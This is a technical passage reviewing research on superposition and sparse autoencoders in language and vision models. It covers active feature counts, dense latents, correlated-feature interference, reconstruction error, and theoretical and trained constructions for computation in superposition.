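Published SAEs differ widely in how many units they activate. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an average of 80 active units per token for an SAE with 16,384 units on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes newer SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. For most users, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends versions with about 262,000 units and 30 to 60 active per token. Fel and colleagues allowed an average of eight active units per image patch.

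Researchers largely choose these numbers, directly in a TopK SAE and through the sparsity penalty in other types. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with anywhere from 15 to 45 active units on synthetic data with an average of 34 active features, adjusting the penalty automatically during training where necessary. The number of active units in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the data have that many active features.

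*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting the wrong number of active units per input can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. For example, if an SAE can activate only one unit per input, it can best reconstruct an input with two active features by learning a direction for their sum.

The table shows what the theory would allow if the Gemma SAE's numbers were right. For 16,384 features and activation vectors with 2,304 dimensions, it gives the largest number of equally strong active features that each method could handle.

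| Decoder and assumptions | Active features |
|---|---|
| Any decoder with a coherence guarantee, best possible directions, every support | 26 |
| Thresholded readout, random directions, typical support | about 44 |
| Basis pursuit, random directions, typical support and signs | about 490 |

Eighty active features are too many for the first two methods but well below the limit for basis pursuit. This still holds if the layer really has a million features, because the limit for basis pursuit is then about 190. The sparsity assumption is therefore plausible for recovery by optimisation but doubtful for a single thresholding step that has to read every feature correctly.

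### Features active on much of the text

An average of 80 active units per token can include units that are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies "dense" units, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Its figures imply that layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B has roughly 120 dense units among 16,384, which together contribute at least 12 active units to an average token.

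To test whether SAE training creates these units, Sun and colleagues removed the activations' components in the subspace spanned by the dense units' directions, then trained a new SAE on the result. It learned almost no dense units. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse units, dense units appeared again. Training the original kind of SAE for longer didn't reduce the number of dense units. The dense activity thus comes from a particular part of the activations, although we can't conclude that each dense unit corresponds to one feature of the network.

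Many of the dense units have recognizable roles. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost any prediction. Others make tokens that begin with a particular letter more likely to come next. One pair of opposite units closely tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction from the activations, that uncertainty fell, but it fell much less when they held the scale of the model's normalisation step fixed. This is evidence that the network uses the direction, not only that an SAE can find it. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found three units that are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image.

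Dense features break the assumption that every feature is rarely active, but a few of them do little harm. If the 120 dense units form 60 opposite pairs, each describing one line, we can project the activation vector onto the 2,244 dimensions perpendicular to those lines, recover the sparse features there, and then subtract them from the original vector to find the dense values. This works as long as the sparse features' directions don't lie mostly within the removed subspace. The projection removes less than 3% of the dimensions, so the appropriate model is a sparse sum plus a small dense part, with a slightly worse constant in the recovery guarantee.

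Some dense units are harder to fit into the framework because their meaning seems to depend on the context. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues generated continuations while pushing the activations towards one unit of such a pair, then asked a language model which unit's examples the continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

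These units may serve as temporary labels for whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that they have a general meaning that is hard to describe. If the labels are temporary, h = Ax can still hold and a decoder can still recover the feature values. But we would also need to know the context to tell which property of the input a feature represents.

### When interference helps

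The simplest case of helpful interference has two features that always have the same value x. If a network stores both in one dimension, each with direction 1/√2, then h = √2·x and each tied readout is h/√2 = x, the correct value. Half of the readout comes from the feature itself and half from interference, so removing the interference would halve the readout.

Prieto and colleagues generalise this to any set of features whose value vectors lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. A linear autoencoder can then choose the dictionary so that AᵀA is the projection onto that subspace, which leaves x unchanged. The interference on feature i is

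Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j) x_j = (1 − ‖a_i‖²) x_i

This is exactly the part of x_i that the shortened direction a_i doesn't supply on its own.

Directions that exploit correlations between features also need smaller weights. Their squared lengths add up to at most d, the number of dimensions, while those of m unit-length directions add up to m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, that is at most 200, compared with 10,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours directions that exploit correlations. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

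For example, the network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members poorly when each appeared alone, with an R² near zero, but reached an R² above 0.5 on real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of that word. When the context suggested the band but the word was absent, the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal.

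Networks use helpful interference in addition to filtering out harmful interference. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. The best geometry depends on the network's width as well as on the data. With 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle, a ReLU network used a circular arrangement when it had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and orthogonal directions when it had twelve.

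Theorems about random dictionaries predict the wrong amount of interference for such arrangements because they assume that the contributions have random signs. With a tolerance of 0.5, Vompa's bound allowed 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose each has a value of 1. If their directions are random, the typical interference on an inactive feature is 0.08. If all 26 are related to the inactive feature and each overlaps with it by only 0.05, the contributions add up to 1.3. A theorem that ignores correlations provides no way to determine whether this is a mistake or a good guess that the related feature is present.

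The theorems can also overestimate the width a network needs, because features that vary together in few dimensions need less width than independent ones. But Prieto and colleagues note that interference between features aligns less well with the right answer when an input's correlations differ from those in training.

Typical-case guarantees that assume independence therefore don't apply when features are correlated. Guarantees for every support hold regardless of how often features occur together, provided the dictionary that training produces meets their conditions. If ten unit-length directions all overlap by 0.05, their sum has a squared length of 14.5, compared with 10 for orthogonal directions. The restricted isometry constant δ₁₀ is then at least 0.45, above the 0.414 that Candes's condition allows for five active features. Basis pursuit may still succeed, but that theorem doesn't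 guarantee it.

It isn't clear how much this mechanism shapes larger models. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two learned features were active together and how much their directions overlapped, which explains 8% of the variance. They note that the method may produce some positive correlation by itself. Multiplying each pair's total co-activation by its overlap and adding up the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructions, which can't be negative. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against co-occurrence as the main explanation of that dictionary's geometry, at least for the features its SAE found.

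### Features that need more than one direction

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and do the same with the days of the week (*Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear*, 2025). They looked for irreducible features, which can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. An angle stored as a point on a circle is irreducible because neither coordinate identifies the angle on its own.

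A circle of directions can represent several separate features rather than one feature that needs two directions. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, each month is a separate word with its own direction, and several months can appear in one passage. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the directions reflect these correlations by forming a circle. A linear decoder recovered the individual months with an R² of 0.98, so the network had stored them as separate features.

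Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding and contrast them with value-coding features, which represent a continuous quantity such as a coordinate. To study value-coding features, they trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Linear probes recovered each city's coordinates from its learned vector, with an average R² of 0.98 on held-out cities. Every pair of cities appeared only once, so correlations between inputs couldn't explain this map in the activations.

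They then tested which directions the network used. Keeping only the value-coding directions, and replacing the other 90% or more of the dimensions with their average, reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the value-coding directions reduced it to 22%. They also tested a network that performed modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Its relevant directions encoded sines and cosines. Keeping only those directions reduced accuracy from 100% to 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%.

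A value on a circle fits h = Ax if we count its cosine and sine as two features. Both can be negative, and both are nonzero at almost every angle. The guarantees still apply if k counts both values and the decoder allows either sign, so a flat multidimensional feature requires only these changes to the model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the related point that sparse coding can still help find features with more complicated geometry.

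The number of features that a researcher finds in the same circle depends on how many active units the SAE allows per input. With one active unit, the SAE needs 63 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 5% of the circle's radius. With two, it can reconstruct the circle exactly from four directions, one for each end of two perpendicular axes.

Curved sets that extend through many dimensions are a bigger problem, because a small group of directions can only approximate them. Fel and colleagues found signs of such structure in DINOv2. Within one image, the activation vectors of the patches form a smooth, low-dimensional set that tends to follow the boundaries of objects. The set stayed smooth after they removed each patch's position information.

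Fel and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of several weighted averages, each with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. One average might combine a few typical animals, while another combines colours. Attention makes this plausible, because each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different parts of the input, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. Smooth activation vectors are consistent with this proposal, but other curved arrangements would also produce them.

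If the proposal is right, recovering unique directions becomes harder. Suppose every activation vector includes contributions from both an animal average and a colour average. We can then add any fixed vector to all the animal directions and subtract it from all the colour directions without changing any activation. The uniqueness guarantees therefore fail for those directions, although the differences between animals or between colours can remain identifiable.

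### The part that sparse dictionaries leave out

Sparse dictionaries never reconstruct a real model's activations perfectly. Fel and colleagues' SAE left nearly 12% of the variance in DINOv2's activations unexplained, and one of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs left 15% unexplained on a layer of Gemma-2-2B.

Neuronpedia's figures for the SAE with 80 active units allow a more detailed estimate. The average activation vector has length 149 and the average reconstruction has length 138. The page also lists a relative reconstruction bias of 1.00, which means that rescaling the reconstructions wouldn't reduce the error. The error is then perpendicular to the reconstruction on average, so by Pythagoras its length is about

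√(149² − 138²) ≈ 56

This is 14% of the squared length of the activation vector, if we treat the averages as typical.

The recovery theorems can treat such a residue as noise, but when it is this large, their worst-case bound is useless. With the constant of 8.8 from Candes, Romberg and Tao's theorem, the bound allows an error of up to 495 in the recovered feature values, which is larger than the error from setting every feature to zero.

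If the residue behaved like independent noise of equal size in every dimension, the features would be much easier to recover. Each unit-length readout would pick up noise of about 56/√2,304 = 1.2, while the SAE's active units have an average value of 6.6. With 80 active features in random directions, approximate message passing would reduce the interference until the total noise was about 1.35. The residue would then only weaken a constant, although it would still hide features with values well below the average. A structured residue, such as one that always points along a few feature directions, could do more damage.

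The share of variance also doesn't measure how much the residue affects the network's predictions. Vompa's TopK SAE on Qwen3-4B left only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained but made the model's predictions measurably worse. A few very large feature values can account for most of the variance, leaving many smaller but useful features in the residue.

Variance that an SAE leaves unexplained isn't proof that features fail to add up. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data were exact sums of features, yet most of their SAE types left about a third of the variance unexplained. Before attributing unexplained variance in a real model to non-additive features, one would have to rule out a wrong dictionary and a wrong encoder, which is difficult without knowing the true features.

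## Limits set by precision, parameters and computation

The recovery guarantees concern a decoder designed to recover every feature value from the activation vector. A network's next layer instead has to compute new features from the existing ones, using limited-precision numbers and a fixed set of weights.

### Bits in an activation vector

A million features have about 3 × 10²³⁵ possible supports of size 50, so specifying one takes

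log₂ C(10⁶, 50) ≈ 782 bits

An activation vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, 84 times as many as are needed to specify which 50 features are active. Recording the 50 values at 8 bits each would add 400 bits. An ideal code that used every bit to specify the support could handle about 7,750 active features, compared with about 370 for basis pursuit. Storage capacity therefore does not limit superposition at this width.

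Shi and colleagues give a general limit on the number of different messages a layer can hold. If each of the layer's d coordinates lies between −R and R, and the layer can't distinguish values closer than δ, the limit is (1 + 2R/δ)^d. Unlimited precision would remove this limit, because the digits of a single real number could encode any amount of information, but a neuron that takes one inner product couldn't make much use of information stored that way.

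Linear readouts need little precision. Suppose 50 features with random directions are active at value 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The typical size of a coordinate and the interference on a readout of unit length are then both about 0.11. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest 0.1, which leaves about ten levels, adds an error of 0.03 and raises the total error from 0.110 to 0.114. Precision matters more for a decoder that removes interference, because rounding is then the main error left.

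### Every feature needs information in the weights

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at least 10³⁵ directions at an overlap of 0.2, but the weights must determine which property each direction stands for. Suppose a layer must be able to move m features to m new directions in any order. There are m! orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 per feature.

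A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits. It could therefore do this for at most about 12 million features, or about 900,000 if each weight carried only one bit. Both numbers are far smaller than 10³⁵.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) applies the same argument to computing new features. The inputs are m features with values 0 and 1, and each of m′ outputs is the AND of two inputs, so it is active exactly when both are. For example, one output could be active exactly when the text is in French and about cooking. Each assignment of input pairs to outputs defines one function in a family, and a single architecture must be able to compute every function in the family, given suitable weights.

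Fixing m′ pairs and varying only their order gives m′! functions, so the weights need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits, even if no more than two inputs are ever active.

A somewhat lower bound holds if the network is allowed some errors. Most inputs with two active features activate none of the chosen pairs, so a network that always returned zeros would usually be right. Adler and Shavit therefore test the network on m′ inputs, one for each pair. If it may fail on a fraction ε of these tests, they keep only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of them, so that its outputs still identify the order it computes. There are at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! such orders. For a million outputs, allowing 10% errors lowers the bound only from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits.

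A network with a fixed number of d × d layers and a fixed precision has a number of bits proportional to d². It therefore needs

d ≥ c√(m′ log m′)

or, the other way round, it can compute at most a constant times d²/log d features. Merely storing the outputs takes a width of order log m′ when few are active. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap between representing features and computing them.

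Storage needs one arrangement of directions, while the computation bound requires an architecture that can handle every function in a family. That bound sets no minimum for any particular function, and a function with a regular pattern may need very few bits.

The prescribed order also matters, because a language model's features can go anywhere. Choosing a million ANDs from a million inputs, without regard to order, still takes about 20 bits per AND. Choosing them from only 2,000 inputs, which form about two million pairs, takes 2 bits per AND. How close a real network comes to the limit therefore depends on how arbitrary its features are, which nobody has measured.

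### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the bound. It gives each input feature a random set of about log m neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its set. The network reads a feature back by averaging over its set. Two random sets rarely share more than a few neurons, so inactive features have readouts of order 1/log m, and a cutoff at 1/2 separates them from active ones.

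Each AND also gets a random set of neurons, called its output channel, and the layer writes both of the AND's inputs to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons receive 1 if both inputs are active, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is, so a ReLU outputs exactly the AND. The network then averages over the set and writes the result in a new random code. Because reading and writing are both linear, their matrices can be combined into a single d × d matrix beforehand, so the network never has to hold a list of m numbers.

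The width has to be large enough to keep stray errors down. An active feature shares a neuron with about (m log² m)/d other features, each of which then reads about 1/log m instead of 0. Each of these writes its small error to a given neuron with probability of about (log m)/d. The total error at a neuron is therefore about

(m log² m)/d²

and stays below 1/4 if d is a large enough multiple of √m · log m. Further thresholding then removes it completely.

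Inputs that appear in many ANDs need separate treatment, because writing one of them activates many channels at once. The full construction, which includes this treatment, computes any list of m′ ANDs with a width of order √m′ · log m′. For a million outputs, this is about 14,000 if we use natural logarithms and set the unknown constant to 1.

The construction assumes at most two active inputs. To handle k active inputs, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the problem and give each copy a random half of the inputs, so that for every active pair some copy contains that pair without the other active inputs. This multiplies the width by about k·2^k·log m. For ten active inputs, k·2^k is about 10,000, and the network would be wider than one with a neuron for every output.

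### Every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of its m inputs. In the simplest version, the inputs are not in superposition. Each neuron is connected to each input at random with probability p and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features a and b gives the readout for their AND.

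Take 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1. About 100 neurons are connected to both a and b, and about 10 of those to any third feature c. On average, the readout for a and b is then:

| Active features | Readout for "a and b" |
|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1.1 |
| a and c | 0.1 |
| c and another feature | 0.01 |

These averages don't depend on m. More inputs only make it more likely that some combination strays far from the average, so Hänni and colleagues need a width that grows only as log⁸ m / ε² to keep every readout within ε. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, which is less than the number of pairs (5 × 10¹¹) but far more than the number of inputs.

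Hänni and colleagues state that when the inputs are also in superposition, a width of order √m is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The layer then makes about d⁴ ANDs readable. This is consistent with the limit of d²/log d because "all pairs" is a single function, so the weights don't have to encode a choice of pairs. The readouts contain the information about which AND goes where, and a later layer needs weights for each one it uses.

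Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer also makes every AND readable when its weights are random Gaussian rather than designed. The linear probe for a AND b gives a neuron a positive weight if both features push it in the same direction and a negative weight if they push it in opposite directions. They suggest that this could explain why researchers have managed to probe language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the property the probe detects.

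### How errors grow and how a layer removes them

One layer's output is the next layer's input, so small errors can build up. If two active features are read as x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 1 + e₂, then computing their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 + e₁ + e₂. In the worst case the error doubles with every layer of ANDs, so an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 1/2 after six layers.

Hänni and colleagues argue that for this reason it isn't enough for some cutoff to separate active inputs from inactive ones. They consider points in a square, with one feature for x₁ > 0 and another for x₂ > 0, and claim that no single layer can make the AND of the two linearly separable. That claim is wrong as stated. Four ReLU neurons can compute

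min(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2

which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The real difficulty is the missing margin. The points (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) should give different answers, but the outputs differ by only 0.002, and slight noise would confuse them.

Their remedy is to put an error-correction layer between the computing layers. It reads every feature and writes it, with random signs, to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons. Each neuron then rounds its value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase built from ReLUs, with steps such as

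3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

This step is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3, so it removes errors smaller than 1/3. Active features can still interfere with each other when they share a neuron, but they share few neurons.

The correction fails if too many small errors meet at one neuron. For fixed k, each neuron takes in about m/√d features. If every readout is off by about 1/√d, with random signs, the errors at a neuron add up to about

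√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays small only if m is below about d^(3/2), which is 262,144 features for a width of 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Adler and Shavit get close to d² instead. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the difference to how accurate the values passed between layers must be. Hänni and colleagues keep every readout close to its true value, while Adler and Shavit only need it to be on the right side of a cutoff. Adler and Shavit can therefore write each feature to about log m neurons instead of √d, so each neuron collects errors from fewer features.

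Hänni and colleagues claim that a network of width about m^(2/3)·k² can reproduce a logical circuit of width m and almost any depth by alternating the two kinds of layer, for nearly all inputs that keep at most k features active throughout. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material. The k² factor also limits the reduction in width. With a million features, the formula gives a width of 10,000 for k = 1 but a million for k = 10, which is no narrower than the original circuit. Like Adler and Shavit's construction, the result establishes a rate of growth and can't be used to determine the width a real model needs.

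Experiments on GPT-2 Small, cited by Hänni and colleagues, provide weak evidence of error correction in a trained model. Small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output. A network that corrects small errors would behave like this, but other mechanisms could produce the same effect.

### The dispute over a trained example

Even when a construction exists, training may not find anything similar. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a "naive" network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the trained network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

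Bhagat and colleagues then found another explanation. The original network received its inputs through a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions and had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Together, these changed the task into fitting

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the overlaps between the embedding directions. The network could lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mx. With M set to zero, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared. It was largest when the entries of M were around 0.03, which is also the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that these were single runs without error bars, and that a simple hand-built solution reproduced the pattern but not the full size of the advantage. Still, the original loss comparison no longer supports computation in superposition.

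Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim also co-wrote the critique. Each feature was zero 98% of the time and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The network again computed half the functions and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The naive solution was 28 times worse on that loss. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 gave a similar result.

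A linear example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one random feature out of 100 is active with value 1, and the network has to pass it through 50 dimensions. If the network copies 50 features and drops the others, the average squared error is 1/2. If it treats all features alike, it can at best return 1/2 for the active feature and spread small errors over the other 99. The active feature then contributes 1/4 to the squared error and the others contribute 1/4 together, so the total is again 1/2. With fourth powers, dropping features still gives an average error of 1/2, but treating them alike gives only about 0.06, because the small errors almost vanish.

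Features did share dimensions in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which was trained with squared error. A likely reason is that the network's final ReLU removes many of the small errors on inactive features. The 50-neuron network ends in a linear map, so those errors remain in its output.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out most of what the network had learned. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input weights average 0.34 on a feature's codeword and −0.02 elsewhere. A positive feature therefore activates its own codeword and pushes the other neurons slightly below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. A negative feature turns its codeword off and activates the other neurons only slightly. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes closest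 to inverting them.

Two tests support this account. In the first, moving one feature's activation values onto another feature's codeword neurons switched the strongest output to that other feature in every case. The second rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers (one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others, and a scale for the output), and the loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. A designed code with five neurons per feature did about as well, provided the overlaps between codewords were first reduced. Without this step, designed codes had 1.7 to 2 times the trained network's loss, so the exact codewords matter less than keeping their overlaps small.

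When a single feature is active, the network returns about 81% of the correct value, which reduces the leakage into inactive outputs. Some of the variation in the input weights remains unexplained.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one small layer. The codewords resemble the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, but the network has no error-correction layer, and its errors don't feed into a second computation. It is also short of neurons but has plenty of parameters, with 10,000 weights for 100 functions. The same is true of the model that learns the all-pairs AND task in *Compressed Computation* (2025). Neither experiment comes near the parameter limit that Adler and Shavit derived.

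Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. They found that its errors were again spread fairly evenly over all the features, but they didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.
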